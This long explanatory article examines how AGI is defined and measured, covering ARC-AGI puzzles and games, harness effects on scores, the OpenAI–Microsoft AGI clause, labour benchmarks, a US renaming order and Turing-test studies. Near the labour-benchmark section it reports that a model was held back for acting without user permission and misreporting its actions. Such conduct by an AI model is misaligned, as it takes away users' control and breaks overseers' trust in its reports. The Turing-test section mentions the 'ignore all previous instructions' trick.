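*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. The doubt is reasonable, because a patient would rather see a doctor who already knows medicine than someone who could learn it unusually fast, and most definitions of AGI count what a system can do, however it learned. But Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting how a system will handle work its developers didn't foresee.

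### A grid puzzle

Chollet's original test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another.

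Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives some typical rules, one of which is to remove everything except the largest shape. A simple puzzle with that rule could go like this:

1. In the first example, the input has a red shape of five cells at the bottom and a blue shape of three cells at the top. Only the red shape remains in the output. The rule could be to keep red shapes, the lowest shape or the largest shape.
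2. The second input has a green shape of four cells at the bottom and a red one of two cells at the top. Only the green shape remains, so the rule isn't about red.
3. The third input has a blue shape of six cells at the top and a green one of three cells at the bottom. Only the blue shape remains, so the rule isn't about being lowest. Keeping the largest shape fits all three examples.
4. The new grid has a yellow shape of seven cells and four smaller shapes. The solver erases the four small ones and leaves the yellow one where it is.

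The answer counts only if every cell is right. Memorising this rule wouldn't help with the next puzzle, which has a different one.

### How the first two versions fell

The early results supported Chollet's view that existing methods were poor at learning unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of handwritten operations. The foundation is a nonprofit that Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report that the record rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. One new method was test-time training, in which a program adjusts its weights on the examples in each puzzle before answering. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation.

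ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but often combined several rules, so people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. That April, o3 scored about 3%, compared with 60% for the average person, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the competition's 85% target that year with open software that runs offline. The best score was 91.25%, up from 24% the year before.

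Some of this progress probably came from extensive training on similar tasks, which Chollet had warned could inflate scores. ARC-AGI puzzles encode each colour as a number. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model matched numbers to colours correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention this code or the name of the test. The foundation believes that leading models had trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A model can also write its own puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times.

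With practice on ARC data alone, a system with no other skills can get a good score on ARC-AGI-1. Researchers at Cognizant trained a small network, with 75 million weights, only on such data. After about four hours on one chip, it solved 76% of the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but only 17% of ARC-AGI-2.

But practice doesn't explain everything. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that answer without reasoning first still did badly on the first version of the test in March 2026, even though its public puzzles had been online for years. The foundation credits reasoning models with some real ability to handle new problems.

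### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

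Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, while later ones combine ideas from earlier levels. Designers had to avoid letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also had to avoid copying existing games or each other's. To check for similarity, they compared programs that solve the games. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

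Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55, called "semi-private", to test companies' models over the internet, with a small risk that they leak. The last 55 are for the competition, and very few people outside the foundation have access to them. The private games are harder than the public ones and use many different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less.

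The leading models all scored below 1% at release. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how they failed. In one game, the player has to turn a container and pour paint from it to copy a picture. By its sixth action, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had learned which key turned the container and which poured the paint, but it never worked out that it should use them together to copy the picture. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves playing it that way.

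### Counting actions

A program can finish many of the levels without understanding them. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that does no learning. It keeps a map of every screen it has seen and searches systematically for untried actions. On a preview version of the test, it typically solved 30 of 52 levels, far more than language models did at the time.

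ARC-AGI-3 therefore counts how many actions a player takes, including those spent finding out how the game works. Thinking between actions is free. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

Squaring penalizes extra actions heavily, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as the person. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

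Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a game with five levels, a system might do this:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | fails | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | never reached | 0 | 0 |
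| **Total** | **15** | | | | **3.42** |

The game score is 3.42/15, or about 23%, although the system finished three of the five levels. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, which is 6/15, or 40%, here. The overall result is the average of all game scores.

### "Humans solve 100%" and an average of 48%

To establish a human baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. According to its paper, 486 participants tried 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

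The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished all of its levels. It doesn't mean that a typical person finished every game, or that anyone did. The human action count for each level comes from roughly the median player among those who completed the level, so people who got stuck don't affect the count.

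In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company used the foundation's records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% under the same formula, apparently on the public games. Both figures can be right. Suppose ten people play a game with five levels:

- Three finish it at the human baseline's pace and score 100%.
- Two finish it but take twice as many actions on every level, so they score 25%.
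- Five complete two levels at the baseline's pace and then give up, so they score 3/15, or 20%.

The average is 45%, even though the game easily meets the requirement that two people finish it. Some commentators missed this difference. For example, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%.

"Human level" on ARC-AGI-3 could mean 48% or 100%, depending on whether the comparison is with everyone who tried or with typical players who succeeded. Earlier versions had the same ambiguity. People solved about 60% of ARC-AGI-2 on average, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an online study of the first version in which people averaged 64% on the public test puzzles.

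The foundation also changed the standard soon after release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was originally the second-best of ten players. The April version of the foundation's paper uses an easier standard, the median successful player. In that version, Opus 4.6 scores 0.50%, up from the 0.25% The Decoder reported at launch.

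### What a model may remember

At first, the foundation tested every model with the same very simple harness. On each turn, the model received the screen and its earlier replies, then responded with an action. The foundation gave it no extra tools and no advice about the games.

It had a good reason for this. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness using a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another. The extra skill came from engineers who had studied the games, so a score with such a harness would partly measure their intelligence.

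GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026. The score puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the model had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics. They found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving its past moves and short notes, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew past 175,000 characters.

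OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The 13.3% and 38.3% scores can fairly be compared because the model and the games were the same. Some reports unfairly compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Opus 5 had scored shortly before, even though OpenAI used the public games and the official leaderboard uses the harder semi-private ones.

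Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report the settings and the cost. He would still forbid harnesses that are built for this test or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that companies are harder to compare when each uses different settings.

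### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it both ways on the semi-private games. Its standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write in its replies. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the company's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several settings of how much the model reasons before acting:

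| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Even the lowest score with the adapter was far above the best score in the standard harness. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model puts more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

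The standard harness tests whether a model can learn a game when it has to decide for itself what to write down. Astra developed a shorthand, with notes such as "extend8 to3" for moving part of a mechanism. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. Using the same interface for everyone also makes it easier to compare companies and stops them from raising their scores with better software around the same model.

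The adapter tests the system that customers can use. It also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, because the foundation's human testers could remember their reasoning from one turn to the next. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so, unlike the Duke harness, it doesn't supply a human solution.

The adapter score is therefore better evidence of whether an AI system can learn unfamiliar games. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under one set of rules, although those rules suit some models better than others. Two models' scores are comparable only if both used the adapter or neither did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without one. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is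 still a very large increase for two months.

Other harnesses give the model more help. One called PRO-LONG let Astra write and run code, which it used to build small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding a route, predicting patrols and fighting. The foundation notes that its human testers had no such tools, so these results aren't directly comparable with theirs.

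### Faster than people, with more practice

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. The foundation found that once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even in games the AI could finish.

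This result concerns actions only. The foundation paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. This cost doesn't count against Astra's intelligence under Chollet's main definition, which doesn't penalise computation, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to use the system.

A more serious limitation is that the action count starts when the system first sees a game, while Chollet's definition also includes what the system knew and practised before that. People have years of experience with objects and perhaps with video games, while a model has been trained on a vast amount of text, and its developers may have added practice on games that resemble the public ones. The foundation's paper identifies such practice as a way to raise scores without improving general ability. Opus 5, for example, had improved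 far less on the private Witness games than on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic hadn't explained the larger gain when The Decoder reported it.

Practice on similar games could therefore explain part of Astra's result. It is less likely to explain all of it, because Astra solved nearly all of the semi-private games, which are new to the model and deliberately unlike the public ones. By Chollet's argument, a large set of unfamiliar games in a quite different format would be a better test of how much is due to practice.

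### Later models

Other companies soon caught up. The adapter scores below come from ARC Prize's results page and its post on Astra. The standard scores for the later models come from Faisal.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
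| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score but scores lower than both OpenAI models when all three use the adapters, so even the ranking depends on the harness. It also has the smallest gap between the two scores, which suggests that it is better at keeping useful notes in its replies.

Many smaller models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 scoring formula exaggerates the difference because it squares a system's efficiency, but a model can clearly be good at ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles and poor at ARC-AGI-3's games. In the competition, where entrants have to run their systems offline, the winning team scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and the $700,000 grand prize remained unclaimed.

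### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. OpenAI presented Astra's score as support for a claim that AGI had arrived. The foundation called the result a major milestone but disagreed with the claim, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation cautioned that the games have a narrow format, rules that never involve chance, and definite goals, while real work is more complicated and often has no clear end. It added that it had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that beating the test wouldn't prove AGI.

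This position is consistent, because failing the test is much stronger evidence than passing it. A machine that can't learn a kind of game that people can learn doesn't meet the foundation's definition, but a machine that can learn it may still be unable to learn other skills.

But the foundation had earlier relied heavily on the gap. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, released with the human data, said, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The foundation may be right that important gaps remain, but in its own results with the adapter, this one had closed by September. In the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% was still below the median successful player's score, though above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

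### A test that keeps changing

*ARC-AGI-3* says the ARC-AGI series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls this gap a moving target by definition. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release a new version every year up to the fifth, each aimed at the largest remaining gap.

A score on "the latest ARC-AGI" therefore doesn't measure a fixed property. A model's score could fall from 95% to 5% when a new version appears, even though the model hasn't changed. The three versions don't form a single scale either, as Inkling 2 Small's results show. A particular version with fixed games, scoring and harness measures something definite, and people can compare systems on it as long as its games stay private.

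Changing the test is still useful, because researchers can't learn what to work on next from a test that every leading model passes. Treating the newest version as the definition of AGI is a problem, though, because designers can always look for a task that current systems fail. Chollet proposed a stopping point in his December 2024 post about o3, writing that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This condition is definite, but one test can't confirm it, because many designers would have to search for such tasks and fail to find any.

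The next version may depart from that condition. Faisal reports that the foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, and that the new version will test the "invention gap", meaning the ability to create new ideas as well as apply known ones. The foundation has also said it is considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves. A test could use the kind of small inventions ordinary people make all the time, such as a new game for a bored child. But if the tasks require discoveries that most people never make, a system that learns as well as most people could still score low.

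## Economic and legal definitions: the OpenAI–Microsoft contract and a US order

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", whereas the ARC-AGI games are deliberately unlike anything people do for a living. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if the rival comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. For several years, valuable rights in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on whether AGI existed.

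### What the Charter's words leave open

"Economically valuable work" could mean only work that someone pays for, or all work that would cost money to replace, including a parent's unpaid childcare. The narrower meaning is easier to measure, because governments collect data on wages. The phrase could also refer to individual tasks or to whole jobs. A system might draft contracts better than a lawyer but be unable to run a case from start to finish. The words "highly autonomous" suggest that OpenAI meant whole jobs.

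Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work depends on the unit chosen, such as jobs, hours or wages, and on whether physical labour counts. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Both figures are below half, so if physical labour counts, a system could outperform people at every one of these jobs and still fall short of "most", unless it also took over enough of the desk work in other jobs. The same system would easily meet the "most" threshold if only cognitive work counted.

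The date of the prices matters too, because automation makes things cheaper. Suppose an economy spends $60 billion a year on desk work and $40 billion on care. AI then learns to do all the desk work for a twentieth of the price, and people buy the same amount as before. At the old prices, AI does 60% of the work. At the new prices, desk work costs only $3 billion out of a total of $43 billion, so AI does 7% of the work. Under current prices, the cheaper AI makes a kind of work, the less that work counts towards AGI. Old prices avoid this, but they go out of date, since most Americans in 1800 worked on farms and machines now do much of that work. The sensible solution is to fix both the list of work and the prices at a stated date.

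Whatever the answers to these questions, the standard is higher than any individual's ability, because no single person outperforms professionals at most kinds of work. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish economy-level AI from human-level AI, which they measure using their ten abilities.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. Willison (2026) traces the wording from that announcement onward in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI, and the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained it.

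The clause was meant to keep investors from controlling a technology that might transform the economy. But it also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since it could then stop sharing its best systems with Microsoft, and gave Microsoft a reason to dispute any declaration. OpenAI was judging a question in which it had a financial interest, using a phrase that nobody had made precise. In practice, its need for Microsoft's money and computers probably discouraged it from declaring AGI too soon.

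A later, unpublished agreement between the two companies, signed in 2023, added a financial test. According to a report by the technology news site The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the contract kept wording close to the Charter's but also required systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold looked many years away.

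This test protected Microsoft, which would keep its access until its investment had paid off or clearly could. OpenAI could get out of the licence only by building profitable products, whether or not they were general. One advantage of the test was that profits are much easier to check than whether a machine outperforms people at most work. But the reported wording required only the "ability" to generate the money, so the companies could still have argued over a forecast.

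Profit is poor evidence of whether an AI system is general. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024, largely from advertising, and a program that chooses adverts is narrow AI. A general system might earn almost nothing, because competition between equally capable systems could push the price down to little more than the cost of running them, or because its developer could give it away.

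OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The new agreement also reduced what Microsoft would lose if AGI were declared. Six months later, another agreement removed the provision that tied those losses to AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | until 2032, including models built after AGI | until 2032, no longer exclusive |
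| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verified AGI, or 2030 if that came first | not stated |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until the panel verified AGI | until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Exclusive access to OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | until AGI | ended |

Under the October terms, OpenAI would still gain from AGI, because it could stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly about 20%. But it now had to convince an independent panel that it had reached AGI. Microsoft also had less reason to resist, since it kept the models either way and, as Fortune reported, held a 27% stake in OpenAI worth around $135 billion. The panel was a clear improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would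 work or what definition it would use.

The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. They are almost certainly right, because the announcement sets fixed dates for terms that used to depend on AGI and does not mention AGI.

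Under the April terms, neither company stood to gain from declaring AGI or denying it. When OpenAI's president welcomed "the AGI era" that September, none of the published terms depended on whether he was right. OpenAI also had less need for a precise definition. The day before the new agreement, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

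### Testing the definition on paid projects

The Charter's idea can still be tested on real work, as Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. They started from the categories of work on Upwork, a freelancing website, and excluded work that requires a physical presence, conversation with the client, or a long wait to see whether it succeeded. The benchmark has 240 projects in 23 categories, most of them supplied by freelancers from work they had already sold.

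The projects include architectural plans, product animations, audio editing, small video games and data analysis. The median one took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while a few cost more than $10,000. Testing works as follows:

1. The AI agent gets the client's brief and the same input files the freelancer had.
2. It works alone and hands in finished files, such as a video or a set of drawings.
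3. Human evaluators compare these with the freelancer's work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept them as at least as good.
4. The majority verdict of three evaluators decides the project, and the agent's score is the percentage it passes.

At launch the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or six. Many failures were basic, such as files that would not open, videos that stopped far too early, or drawings that looked like a child's. Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, which would be about 99 projects out of 240. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

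The score has risen a lot in 13 months, but it is still short of "most". If the projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, too little to bring the score to half. The index is also slightly easier to satisfy than the Charter's definition, because an agent passes if it equals the freelancer, while the Charter requires it to do better.

The choice of unit matters here as much as in the definition. The headline score gives a $20 project the same weight as a $10,000 one. Mazeika and colleagues also added up the prices of the projects each agent completed. Manus, the best agent at launch, completed projects worth $1,720 out of more than $140,000, which is a little over 1% and about half its headline score.

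OpenAI published GDPval, another test of valuable work, in September 2025. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons, and that GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 70.9% that December. Someone who used GDPval could have said in late 2025 that AI equalled professionals at most of the work tested, while the Remote Labor Index put the figure below 3%.

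The main reason is that the tests divide work differently. GDPval sets separate, fully specified tasks, such as writing a report from supplied documents. The index sets whole projects, often with several kinds of files, and one unusable file can spoil the rest of the project. The index is therefore closer to what the Charter describes, though GDPval covers a wider range of occupations.

Neither test covers most of the economy. The index omits nursing, building, cooking and other physical work, as well as teaching, sales and management, which depend on dealing with people. It also omits office work done before the brief is written, such as finding out what a client wants. Freelance projects end when the client accepts the work, so they don't test whether a system can remember last month's decisions or answer for mistakes found a year later, as an employee must. Passing every project would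 show that a system can replace many freelancers, but it would not test the rest of the Charter's definition.

Showing that a system is "highly autonomous" requires separate evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. Infobae cites METR results from May 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 completed tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate. Most employers would want a higher success rate before leaving a worker unsupervised. At 80%, the task length fell to 70 minutes.

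Autonomy also requires judgement about when to stop and ask. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, it sometimes acted without the user's permission and did not always report its actions accurately. An agent that does this could score well on finished projects and still be a bad employee.

### A new name for artificial intelligence

The next day, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. The order does not change the wording of laws or require agencies to change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

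Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Public opinion was probably another motive. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reprints the whole order, cites a poll in which 71% wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% opposed a new data centre in their community.

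The order justifies the new name by citing the abilities of "today's frontier systems", the most advanced ones. But its third section applies the name to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment.

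A spam filter and Stockfish both fit this description. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" in a much stricter sense, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the president was taking over an existing technical term. The federal usage has no threshold of performance or breadth, so it is not evidence that any system is superintelligent in the older sense. It may also confuse readers, who will have to check whether a federal report on the risks of SI concerns a chatbot, a fraud detector or a hypothetical machine that no one can control.

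California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a contrary order on 30 September. Its text, given in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, tells state agencies to keep using "Artificial Intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it, unless the law requires otherwise. The order adds that a new name cannot distract "a person of normal intelligence" from a failure to deal with the technology's risks. Like the federal order, it changes no system's legal status. The same program could now be called SI in a federal report and AI in a Californian one, even though its abilities are the same.

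The federal order led the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, to announce that it was updating its wording. But the order places no obligations on private companies and has no penalties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name* (2026) explains. In October, Trump posted that the White House considers people who say "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". He later said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

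The part of the order most likely to matter gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send Trump a proposed legal definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the abilities the order describes. He also had to assess whether it should change or replace the existing definition of AI. No text appears to have become public by early December. Arnold & Porter had noted that the order does not say whether the proposal will be published, so Kratsios may have missed the deadline or delivered the proposal privately.

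A new definition as broad as the current one would still classify spam filters as Super Intelligence. To set a threshold of ability instead, its drafters would have to specify which tasks count, which people to compare the system with and who does the testing. Agencies use the existing definition in contracts, reporting rules and grant programmes. Only Congress can replace it everywhere, and if it chose a narrower definition, those contracts, rules and programmes could stop covering simple systems that they cover now.

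## The claims of 2026 that human-level AI has arrived

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so in his 1950 paper he replaced it with the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and decides which is the person. Turing expected that by about 2000 a machine would play well enough that an average judge had no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Language models passed a stricter version of the game in 2025. In 2026 several academics and executives said that human-level general AI already existed.

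### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen ran the Turing test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025). In each round, a judge chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then picked the one that seemed human. A typical round had only eight messages.

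They tested three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. They ran GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the judge it was human. The "persona" set also told it to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly writes fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

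| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges can't tell a machine from a person, they should pick the machine as the human about half the time. In both groups, they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so it seemed human more often than the real people did. ELIZA, which served as a check on the judges, lost 77% of its games, whereas it would have won about half if they had simply been guessing.

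This 50% standard is stricter than Turing's forecast that a machine would win 30% of games. GPT-4.5 and Llama reached 30% even without the persona.

The scores are a poor guide to general ability, however. GPT-4o can write programs and translate between languages, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's own words into questions, yet they won about equally often. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it got different instructions, although its knowledge and reasoning hadn't changed. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something that any AI would know was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a machine did better if it hid much of its ability. Jones and Bergen themselves call the game a test of humanlikeness.

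They don't think GPT-4.5 won by superficial tricks alone, because in every game it had to seem more human than a real person. This argument is only partly convincing, because a judge who relies on style may prefer a machine that writes naturally to a person who writes stiffly, and style was the most common reason judges gave for their choices.

The experiment shows that a language model can replace a stranger in a short text conversation without the other person noticing, which is useful to fraudsters as well as companies. It doesn't show that a model could fool an expert for an hour. Judges did best when they said something strange or tried a known trick for disrupting chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either.

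### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published by *Nature* in February, answered yes, based on much broader evidence than the imitation game. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. (One of them is Leon Bergen, not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the experiment with Jones.) They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Their argument is roughly this:

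1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. People recognise it in each other from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. Language models now show the same kinds of behaviour across many fields, often at a higher level than most people.
4. The same evidence should count equally for people and machines, so language models have general intelligence.

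Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists four things that Chen and colleagues don't require of human-level AI. A system needn't be perfect, because human experts make mistakes. It needn't master every field, because nobody does. It also needn't work like a brain or be superintelligent.

They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
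- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

In February they judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because hardly any people reach it. AI has since come much closer to it in mathematics, with results such as the proof that VP ≠ VNP.

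The step from behaviour to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes as using explanatory reasoning to justify a hypothesis. Someone who sees a wet street in the morning may conclude that it rained overnight. If they then see a street-cleaning lorry, the wet street becomes much weaker evidence of rain. The argument in *Nature* therefore depends on whether something other than intelligence could explain what language models do.

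### Look-up tables and known mechanisms

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks a machine could converse as well as a person without being intelligent. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he imagines a huge look-up table that stores a good reply to every possible message. Nobody would call it intelligent. He also compares judging a mind to judging whether an apple in a shop grew on a tree. A glance is normally enough, but a shopper who knows that factories are making convincing fakes needs better evidence. Maudlin thinks people are in that position with computers.

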